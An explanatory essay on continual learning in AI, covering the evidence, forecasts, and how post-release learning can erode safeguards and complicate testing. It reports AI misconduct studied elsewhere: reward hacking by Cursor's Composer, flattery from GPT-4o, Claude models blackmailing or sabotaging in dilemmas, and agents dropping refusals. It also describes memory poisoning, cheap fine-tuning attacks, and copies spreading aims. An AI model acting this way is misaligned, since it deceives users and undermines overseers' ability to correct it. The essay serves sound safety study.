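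Pooling is also hard to reconcile with the first step of Patel's argument. If the valuable knowledge is how one laboratory prepares its slides, it is of little use to another laboratory, and a customer may not want it shared. Copies can usefully share more general knowledge, such as which features to check when slides look unfamiliar, but the benefit may level off early, as it did after two users in the puzzle experiments by Lenton and colleagues. The next section covers the risks of spreading a bad lesson to every copy.

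Patel himself doesn't expect the first company with a learning system to pull far ahead of the others. In his December essay he predicts that progress will come in steps, as it did with in-context learning, and that competitors will copy each advance. Greenblatt adds that if learning efficiently takes a lot of computation, even a very capable learner might not improve very fast.

### Whether the world is too big for a fixed model

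Patel's argument is about jobs and businesses. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed make a more general one, the big world hypothesis, in their interview with Sequoia Capital. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximation.

A hypothetical delivery agent shows why learning on the job might make AI more useful. The agent can store 100 of the 10,000 facts about a town. In any week it needs about 50 of them, most of which it also needed the week before. If its developers choose the 100 facts in advance, they can cover only 1 per cent of the town. If the agent can replace facts it no longer uses with new ones, it can have nearly everything it needs each week. This helps even if the town stays the same, because the agent needs different facts as its route changes.

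Building larger agents helps but may not solve the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to represent. An agent that can't fit the workings of the world into its weights has to decide over time what to keep and what to forget, so some forgetting is part of doing the job well. The hypothesis also explains why Sutton and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", since any program that generates the data is also much simpler than the world.

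*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, according to which capable models tend towards the same representation of reality. If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated tasks might discover how the world works and then handle real situations without further learning.

Both hypotheses could be true of different kinds of knowledge. Physics and the principles of accounting are much the same everywhere, so a fixed model can learn them once. That a particular client hates pie charts doesn't follow from any general principle, and even a perfect model of the world's regularities would have to be told. ("The world" in this sense includes a great many clients.)

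Sutton and Javed have a harder time showing that the weights have to change. In the delivery example, a frozen model that rewrote its 100-line notebook would do just as well as one that updated its weights. They need the further claim that notes can't hold some of the knowledge an agent needs, which is the disagreement about notes and weights again. The hypothesis also doesn't determine how often updates should come. A new model every few months may be enough to keep up with a programming language, but it is too slow to keep up with the traffic on this morning's route.

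### What models have achieved without it

The main evidence against treating continual learning as essential is how much AI models have done without lasting changes to their weights. They now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved famous open conjectures. In November 2026, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

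This counts against part of what Patel wrote in December 2025. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would work out the algorithm for human-level AI, which people had failed to do for most of a century. People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for much longer. Designing a learning algorithm is a different sort of problem, but an AI that learns poorly on the job can evidently still solve some very hard problems.

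Mathematics suits a frozen model because most of the relevant knowledge is public, the problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and Lean can reject a mistaken step at once. Progress can also accumulate in files. A proof of 17.4 million lines is far too long to fit in any current context window, so producing it must have relied on stored results. A system can therefore build up a great deal of knowledge without changing its weights, at least where that knowledge can be written down exactly.

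A model that writes most of the code still does only part of an engineer's job. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told Patel in September 2026 that models can write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times more productive. Work slows down wherever the model has worse judgement than a person or can't check itself well enough. If writing code takes 60 per cent of an engineer's time and becomes instant, the engineer gets through only two and a half times as much work. Schulman doesn't blame a lack of continual learning in particular, but people's judgement about a specific project improves with experience.

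Patel's argument still applies to work that depends on private facts, unspoken preferences or changing conditions. An editor has to learn one channel's audience, a maintenance technician has to learn one factory's machines, and a forecaster of delivery delays has to cope with new suppliers and routes. *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (2026) points out that relationships learned from historical data may become unreliable as business conditions change, while the outcomes that would correct a model aren't immediately available. It proposes that the model generate its own training signals in the meantime. The example suggests that learning on the job can be hardest where it would help most, because slow feedback makes it difficult to determine what the model should learn.

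### Benefits measured in use

Cursor has some of the best evidence from a working product. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turned these responses into training. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

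0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model does best by making only suggestions that users are more than 25 per cent likely to accept. The training method needs user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. A full cycle took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, a real but limited improvement. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain compared the new model only with the old one, so the figures don't show how much a single round of training on the same sort of data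 would have achieved.

When Cursor applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, measures of users' behaviour improved by only 2 or 3 per cent, and the model found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues report that the company at first discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately when it was likely to fail, to avoid being penalised. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, ranked below both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on several outside coding tests, though it led on Cursor's own test.

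Cursor trains both models on the combined reactions of many users, so neither learns the habits of one workplace. The company says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would test Patel's argument more closely.

Predicting when machines will need maintenance is a more local task, and factories often can't keep all their old data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, developed a way to replay old data without storing any. It relies on a mathematical result about a broad class of neural networks, which holds that training drives the weights θ towards a sum of contributions from individual training examples:

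θ ≈ Σ λᵢ · ∇Φ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, ∇Φ(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output for that example, and λᵢ is how much the example counts. The method starts with random inputs and adjusts them until the sum on the right matches the network's weights. By then the inputs resemble the old training data, and the network can train on them together with the new data. Adding this method to several existing ones, including elastic weight consolidation and ordinary replay, reduced forgetting on standard image collections.

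In a paper with the same main title, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested the method at Bosch, the engineering company. They used measurements from a high-volume precision-machining process to predict maintenance needs, then applied the method to streaming data from Bosch's machines. They report large performance gains in all their experiments. This is evidence that remembering old patterns helps in a real factory, though better predictions lead to savings only if they change when people repair the machines. The theory also covers only certain simple designs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. And a company whose own rules prevent it from keeping old data might hesitate to use the network, because anyone with the weights could reconstruct that data.

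There is similar evidence from robots. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts which of a robot's attempts will fail and keeps updating its final layer after deployment. It ranked failures better than a frozen monitor in four of five sets of simulated tests, though in the main set the advantage was small enough that its 95 per cent confidence interval reached zero. In the fifth set, the frozen monitor was the best of all the monitors tested. On recorded runs of real robot arms, the updating monitor did better than the frozen one after an unannounced change of task or control software, with every control model tested.

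### Forecasts of when it will arrive

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he would give even odds for the end of 2028, because AI that was superhuman at coding would speed up research into everything else, including learning. Mowshowitz also leaned toward an earlier date than Patel's.

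Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was an easier problem than it looked. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more cautious that October. Willison (2025) reports in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy thought the "year of agents" would more likely be a decade, where an agent is something one could employ like an intern. He gave the lack of continual learning as one of the reasons.

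In December 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that continual learning would probably be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. He was too optimistic, unless "satisfying" means something quite modest. With the year almost over, the best-known public models still have frozen weights, and the best agent in Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. In September Millidge still listed a failure to solve continual learning among the things that might stop AI from transforming the world by 2036, though he thought that outcome unlikely.

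Patel predicted that same December that the laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. The first prediction came roughly true, and the second is still open. Cursor began updating Composer from users' reactions every few hours, though it called this "real-time RL", and Volcengine launched a model that it promised to update several times a month.

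In February 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would solve most of the problem, well enough for practical purposes, and that this would be clear within the year. This prediction is the hardest of the three to judge. Skill files and memory have become standard in agents, and frozen models have done remarkable work with them. But agents still often fail to save, find or use the right lesson without expert guidance, so the prediction looks better for mathematics and coding than for Patel's video editor.

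Frequent model updates arrived sooner than *AI 2027* predicted. As Kokotajlo described the scenario in the reply to Patel, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, partly on data from real work, with a clumsy version in early 2027 and better methods later that year. Cursor was already updating Composer several times a day in March 2026. Its method is clumsy, much as the scenario predicted, because thousands of users have to react before the model learns anything.

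## How continued learning can change a system's values and safeguards

A chatbot's refusal to help with fraud is a learned behaviour, and later training can damage it just as it can damage the ability to do long division. Developers add most safeguards near the end of a model's training. If the model then keeps learning from customers' work, refusing becomes an old skill, and the new data may contain nothing that reinforces it.

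Forgetting is one cause of drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or values away from those it had when its developers tested it. A system's values here are what it consistently favours or avoids across situations. Drift can also come from bad lessons in training, users' reactions, the system's own notes, hostile outsiders, the system's own reflection or other copies of the system. Some of these kinds of drift have happened in products and others only in experiments, while drift through reflection is still conjecture.

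### Forgetting how to refuse

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary datasets of instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the worst grade.

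| Model and training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, questions about images | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Catastrophic forgetting is one possible explanation. Another is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so a model trained only to be helpful will refuse less. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories. Higher learning rates generally made the damage worse, as they do for other kinds of forgetting.

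Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, which is a form of replay. With 500 examples, the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, but with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent, so doubling the number didn't help. But the examples came from another group, not from OpenAI, and OpenAI had originally trained the model's safeguards with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what replaying the original training would do.

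A model can lose its safeguards even when it writes its own training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models' scores on a standard safety test gradually declined, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one of these models' share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

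A deployed system would go through many rounds of training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on four harmless tasks, one after another: following instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

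| Training method | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| A random sample of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty for departing from the original model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Adapters kept from overlapping | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Only examples with medium-sized gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

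Bach and colleagues developed the method in the last row. It measures the length of each training example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the weights, and keeps the 20% of examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The examples with the longest gradients tended to have very short answers. A chat model would normally answer a medical question with a paragraph, so training it to reply with a single letter requires a large change. The examples with long gradients also moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Some of the loss of safeguards may therefore be a side effect of teaching a different style of answer.

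Standard remedies for forgetting helped unevenly. Elastic weight consolidation halved the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen 2.5 but hardly changed it on Llama. A likely reason is that such methods protect whatever their users measure as important, usually task performance. If the KL penalty covered only the new tasks' questions, as is common, it couldn't measure changes in how the model answers harmful questions.

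Selecting examples takes about 51 per cent more computation and doesn't remove the problem. Before any of this training, harmful requests succeeded against Qwen 2.5 only about 2 per cent of the time. This rate also varied widely between stages, so users of a model that averaged 10 per cent could have had a much less safe version for a while.

### Bad lessons that spread

Training can also introduce bad behaviour that the original model didn't show. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, meaning that it acted against what its developers and users intended, after it was trained to write insecure code without telling the user. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) gives a fuller account. The training set had 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained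 a security flaw and no comment. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to coding 20 per cent of the time, compared with zero before. For example, it recommended that AI enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent.

The models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so this effect is different from forgetting how to refuse. It did not appear in control experiments that trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. The answers in the two insecure sets were identical, so the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. If it learns to be the kind of assistant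 that slips flaws into people's code, it may behave like that assistant elsewhere.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. Reward hacking matters most for continual learning because it can arise without anyone writing bad examples. Composer's deliberate tool errors were a case of reward hacking. Cursor described no wider harm from them, but a system that learns from live use can learn to reward hack before anyone notices.

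Stopping training early doesn't look like a solution. When Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps, they found no simple point at which it had learned the task but not the wider misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules on one narrow dataset. Among the strong runs, none fit the data as well as the others while being better aligned overall.

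These experiments probably overstate the danger to an ordinary workplace agent. Every example in the main training set was bad, while a customer's records would contain mostly honest work. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the misbehaviour is uneven, and it was stronger when a question's format resembled the training data. The effect is well established in the laboratory, but it is less clear how much bad data it takes in a mixed stream of real work.

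### Learning to please users

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed how users' reactions can change a model's character. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

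A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. If u is the weight on users' ratings, the candid answer's advantage is

(1 − u) · (0.8 − 0.5) + u · (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.3 − 0.8u

Training favours candour at u = 0.2, where the advantage is 0.14, and flattery at u = 0.5, where it is −0.10. A change in the weights of the signals is enough to cause this shift, even if nobody decides that the model should flatter people.

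OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

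GPT-4o was a frozen model, but its sycophancy is good evidence about the effects of training on user feedback, and a service like Cursor's relies on much the same signal. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can approve of an answer within seconds, but the harm from bad advice may not appear until months later, and the company may never hear of it.

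Frequent updates also help here, because a developer that can release a new version in five hours can correct a fault just as quickly. This helps with a sudden change that users complain about, but a model that becomes slightly more agreeable every day may never provoke enough complaints for anyone to act, especially if the users who notice the change enjoy it.

### Drift with frozen weights

An agent can drift without any training. Shao and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, which worked through a set of software bugs three times and saved strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without them and 54.4 per cent with them. The strategies also raised the share of requests it complied with successfully from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the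 remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it apparently tried to comply and failed.

The strategies were about fixing bugs, so it isn't obvious why they had this effect. Shao and colleagues think agents rely too much on past experience without reflecting on it. But the study only compared an agent with the strategies to one without them, so any long passage of coding advice might have caused some of the damage.

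The cause is clearer in the customer service experiments. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 72B handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and saved records of how customers rated them. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings, regardless of the shop's interests. One rewarded mistake was enough to cause this change, whereas self-training had worn away the safeguards of the Absolute Zero models gradually.

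To measure how susceptible other models were to this, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, each showing a shortcut that had earned good feedback. In one medical case, the agent had received good feedback for reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same response to someone who had been shot. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut about 72 per cent of the time on average, and none did so without the stored experiences. The researchers designed these experiences to reward shortcuts, so the figure measures how easily such experiences mislead a model. Real experiences will often be less misleading.

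Stored programs can also cause drift. In another test, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in patients' ages and postcodes, which could be enough to identify them. It worked as written, but the medical records had different requirements.

Instructions help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and judge each case for themselves, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, and the use of harmful shortcuts fell from about 72 to 51 per cent. Deleting the stored strategies would have restored the coding agent completely, since its weights had never changed, but it would also have removed everything useful in them. To keep the useful entries, someone would have had to identify which ones caused the harm.

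### Deliberate poisoning

Outsiders can also try to teach a system bad behavior on purpose. Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay is often cited as a warning about systems that learn from the public, although many of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to repeat. It is therefore better evidence of how quickly people will attack such a system than of how much the system can learn from them.

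Attacks on the memory of current agents are closer to real learning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how an agent can save planted text from a web page and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual visible at either time. In one experiment the survey covers, attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries got their entries into its memory 98.2 per cent of the time. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

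Attackers can target a model's weights too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the share of its responses given the worst grade for harmfulness rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Another ten examples contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to adopt a completely obedient persona, yet they raised the share from zero to 87.3 per cent. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried had flagged these examples, so a filter that looks for harmful text in each example would miss some attacks.

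In those experiments, however, the attackers chose all the training data. If a service trains one model on the reactions of thousands of users, ten bad examples will probably be outweighed by the rest and have little effect. An agent's memory lacks this protection, because the agent may retrieve a single planted note on its own and follow it. A service that trained separate weights for each customer would also lose most of this protection. Continual learning is attractive because a system can learn quickly from one person's explanation, but faster learning also lets one malicious person teach it more.

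### Reflection on aims

A more speculative argument holds that an agent could change its own values by thinking about them. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent on a long project has to consider whether its subgoals are worth pursuing.
2. This habit may extend to its main aims, especially if its instructions conflict or don't cover a new situation.
3. The agent may then adopt a simpler principle that seems to explain its separate values.
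4. If it learns continually, it keeps this conclusion and applies it to later work.
5. The simpler principle may permit things that the original values ruled out.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the third step value systematization. People do something similar when they start from everyday moral rules and become utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall wellbeing. Utilitarianism has led some people to care more about animals, but an extreme version could lead someone to endorse killing to end suffering.

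Suppose the online shop's agent has learned to be honest, answer quickly and handle returns fairly. It might conclude that the purpose of all three is to keep customers satisfied, and write that down as its guiding principle. When a parcel is later lost, the agent tells the customer it is on its way, because that answer keeps the customer satisfied. Nobody trained the agent to lie, and each step of its reasoning may have looked sensible.

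The second step, in which an agent reflects on its own values, is the easiest to doubt. An agent can consider whether a database query will help with a report without considering whether it should be writing reports, and developers can train agents not to question their instructions. An agent with one clear aim also has less reason to reorganize its values than one with conflicting aims. Even if an agent does reflect, well-established values may survive, and reflection might correct a bad value as easily as it damages a good one.

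Within a session, models already reason about what they should do, but the drift experiments described above didn't test whether agents reorganize their aims over months of work. So far, the only support for this route is argument and an analogy with people.

### Spread between copies

When many copies of an agent share a memory, a lesson that one of them learns can reach all the others. Suppose 1,000 copies work for a company, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day of writing down a harmful lesson. With separate memories, about one copy a day is affected. With a shared memory, the chance that at least one harmful lesson enters it on a given day is

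1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and every copy may then retrieve it. On the other hand, the company has only one store to check and clean, whereas with separate memories it has 1,000.

Researchers have demonstrated part of this route in models that learn through changes to their weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1, misaligned by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequences that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest, which could make that model misaligned too. If copies of a system learn from one another's outputs, misalignment may therefore spread between them even when a person who reads those outputs finds nothing wrong.

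Copies might also spread values on purpose, though this is more speculative. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that if any copy came to want long-term influence, it would have a reason to pass this aim on to later copies, while a copy without such an aim would not. Harmless values could then become less common because the copies that hold them have no reason to spread them. In documented cases, chatbots have encouraged users to post text that calls up the same persona in other chats. With shared memory, copies could pass on such text without users' help. Storing lessons as text makes them easier to inspect but also easier to copy, since an agent can duplicate a file much more easily than a large model's weights.

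### What better retention would do

Methods that reduce forgetting would help a system keep its safety training, but most of them preserve bad lessons just as well. A model with a single weight shows why. The weight is at 1, new data pull it towards 0, and a penalty of strength k, as in elastic weight consolidation, pulls it back. Training minimizes

½ · w² + (k/2) · (w − 1)²

and the weight settles at w = k/(1 + k). With k = 3, it stays at 0.75. If 1 stands for safe behaviour and the new data are harmful, the penalty has prevented three-quarters of the damage. If 1 stands for a bad lesson and the new data are a correction, it has prevented three-quarters of the correction.

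If the refund agent trained its weights on its records every night, it might have months of records in which refunds earned high ratings by the time someone noticed the refunds. Replay would keep mixing these records into its training, including the training meant to correct the agent. Similarly, in the experiments on changed facts, self-distillation preserved old skills well but failed to replace outdated facts.

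Forgetting can also remove something harmful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents that made it less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. That is reassuring, but in more realistic tests of chats and agents, training the same model on documents meant to improve alignment gave about the same scores as training it on the harmful ones, which is discouraging for efforts to improve alignment this way.

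*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work to correct older Claude models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work to reach a goal. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

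A quite different dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. It also led to better results in a separate assessment of general behaviour than training on the test-like dilemmas did.

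Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Judging by OpenAI's results, there was no reason to expect this, but the two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Anthropic also chose the later training tasks itself, and training a model to meet a customer's sales targets might put more strain on its values than those tasks did.

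In December 2026, seven months after this result, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Lindsey was judging alignment training as a whole, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found that the obvious one generalized badly but a few others did well. Together they suggest that lasting and general improvements are possible, but that developers can't yet count on them.

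If a system's good behaviour doesn't extend to some unfamiliar kind of work, the gap matters more when the system keeps learning, because it also trains on what it does in new situations. It may behave badly there, be rewarded for it, and learn to keep doing it.

### What safety researchers expect

In 2026, ten people responded to a survey of AI safety researchers about how likely they thought such changes were, conducted for a series of essays on continual learning. One of them didn't want their answers published. The other nine included staff at the evaluation organization METR and at Redwood Research, as well as several students. Respondents could skip questions, so some results come from only six or seven people, and they had been reading drafts of the essays' arguments.

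Eight of nine survey respondents expected continually learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant drift in the goals of early transformative agents, which the survey defined as agents able to do the work of most full-time jobs or earn over half the world's wages. Everyone who answered the question thought continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through training.

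The survey respondents disagreed about almost everything else. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest estimates were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven thought it less than 50 per cent likely that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought it more than 50 per cent likely that the first transformative AI would be such an agent. With so few respondents, one person changing their mind would move these results by 14 to 17 percentage points, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement than of what the field believes.

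One respondent compared predicting the motives of such agents to predicting human cultural evolution, because the motives would result from much deliberate reasoning. Others saw advantages for safety, because developers could correct small faults more easily while a system is in use and steer it by adding clearly marked examples of good and bad behaviour to its memory.

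## Testing and overseeing a system that changes after release

If a company had tested the customer service agent described above after 50 rounds of conversations, it would have found nothing wrong. By round 60 the agent had learned that refunds earn high ratings, so the test result would no longer have described its behaviour.

### What a pre-release test can show

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that tests of a learning system expire. The argument runs roughly as follows:

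1. A test measures how a system behaves in its current state.
2. How the system behaves later depends on its state at that time.
3. A system that learns after release changes its state.
4. Some of these changes affect the behaviour that the test measured.
5. The test result doesn't reveal which changes do this, or how much.
6. So the result alone can't establish how the system behaves now.

Its example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals or annoyed developers with a legitimate purpose. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns that an objection usually means the refusal was a mistake, and it gives in more often. Six months later, the pre-release report on its refusals no longer describes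 the model people are using.

Many changes to a system after release don't affect the behaviour that was tested. If an agent saves a client's new address, its earlier result on a malware test is almost certainly still valid. A developer can also limit how far the system may move from the tested version, or restrict it to learning through notes that people can read. Evaluators can then use the earlier result, together with the limit on change, to draw a conclusion about the present system.

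A limit on how far a system can diverge from its tested version must be very strict to guarantee much about safety. The bound that Luo and colleagues proved for forgetting also applies to safety failures. To guarantee that the failure rate rises by no more than 2 percentage points for answers of up to 500 tokens, the average KL divergence from the tested version must be at most 0.0000016 per token. Most real changes do much less damage than this worst case, so a looser limit may work well in practice, but the developer would then be relying on experience rather than a guarantee.

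Readable changes can also have surprising effects. The coding agent whose refusals fell by almost half had saved only strategies for fixing bugs. Someone who read them probably wouldn't have predicted the drop in refusals.

How long a test result stays valid therefore depends more on what the system has learned since the test than on how much time has passed. A result for an agent that has saved three addresses in a year may still hold, while a result for an agent that trains on thousands of conversations a day may be out of date within a week.

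### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually put safety training and testing at the end of a model's development, so that no later training can undo them. If the model keeps learning from its users, that learning comes after both. Stephanie Chan makes this point in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given in 2025 and 2026, and adds that present methods of safety training and testing are too expensive to repeat continually.

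A developer could still repeat part of the safety training, for example by mixing some of it into every update. Mixing in safety data only partly protected the model that Qi and colleagues tested, though a developer with its original safety data might do better.

A system that learns from everything it does may also learn from repeated tests, and it could become good at them without becoming safer in use. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it, as long as nothing from the test reaches the deployed system.

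Developers also protect models by leaving dangerous material, such as detailed information about biological weapons, out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that this was the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. A frozen model can still read such material in its context, but it can take in only a limited amount and loses it when the session ends. A system that learns from its work could retain the material and build on it for months. Developers can also filter what the system learns after release, and if it learns by writing notes, they can check the notes. But the protection is then only as good as this later filtering. Monitoring designed for fixed models may also become less effective when a system keeps changing.

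### Simulated histories and forecasts

Retesting a system after every update would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that update often and learn separately for each user. They propose studying how behaviour changes over a whole history of use. They call a system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) its behavioural profile, and the path of this profile over time its trajectory. Evaluators should determine which profiles a system can reach and how likely each is, and forecast where a particular deployed copy is heading.

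To find which profiles a system can reach, evaluators run many copies of it through long simulated histories in a sandbox, a closed test environment. They can script the inputs, including deliberate attempts to corrupt the system, or use simulated users who react to what it does. They can also let the system choose its own next step, as an agent does when it picks a tool. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning, run ordinary capability and safety tests, then resume it.

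Suppose evaluators put 200 copies of the online shop's agent through a simulated year and test each one every month. If six copies end up refunding everyone, they can estimate that about 3 per cent of copies would do so in similar conditions, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The evaluators couldn't get that estimate from a single test before release.

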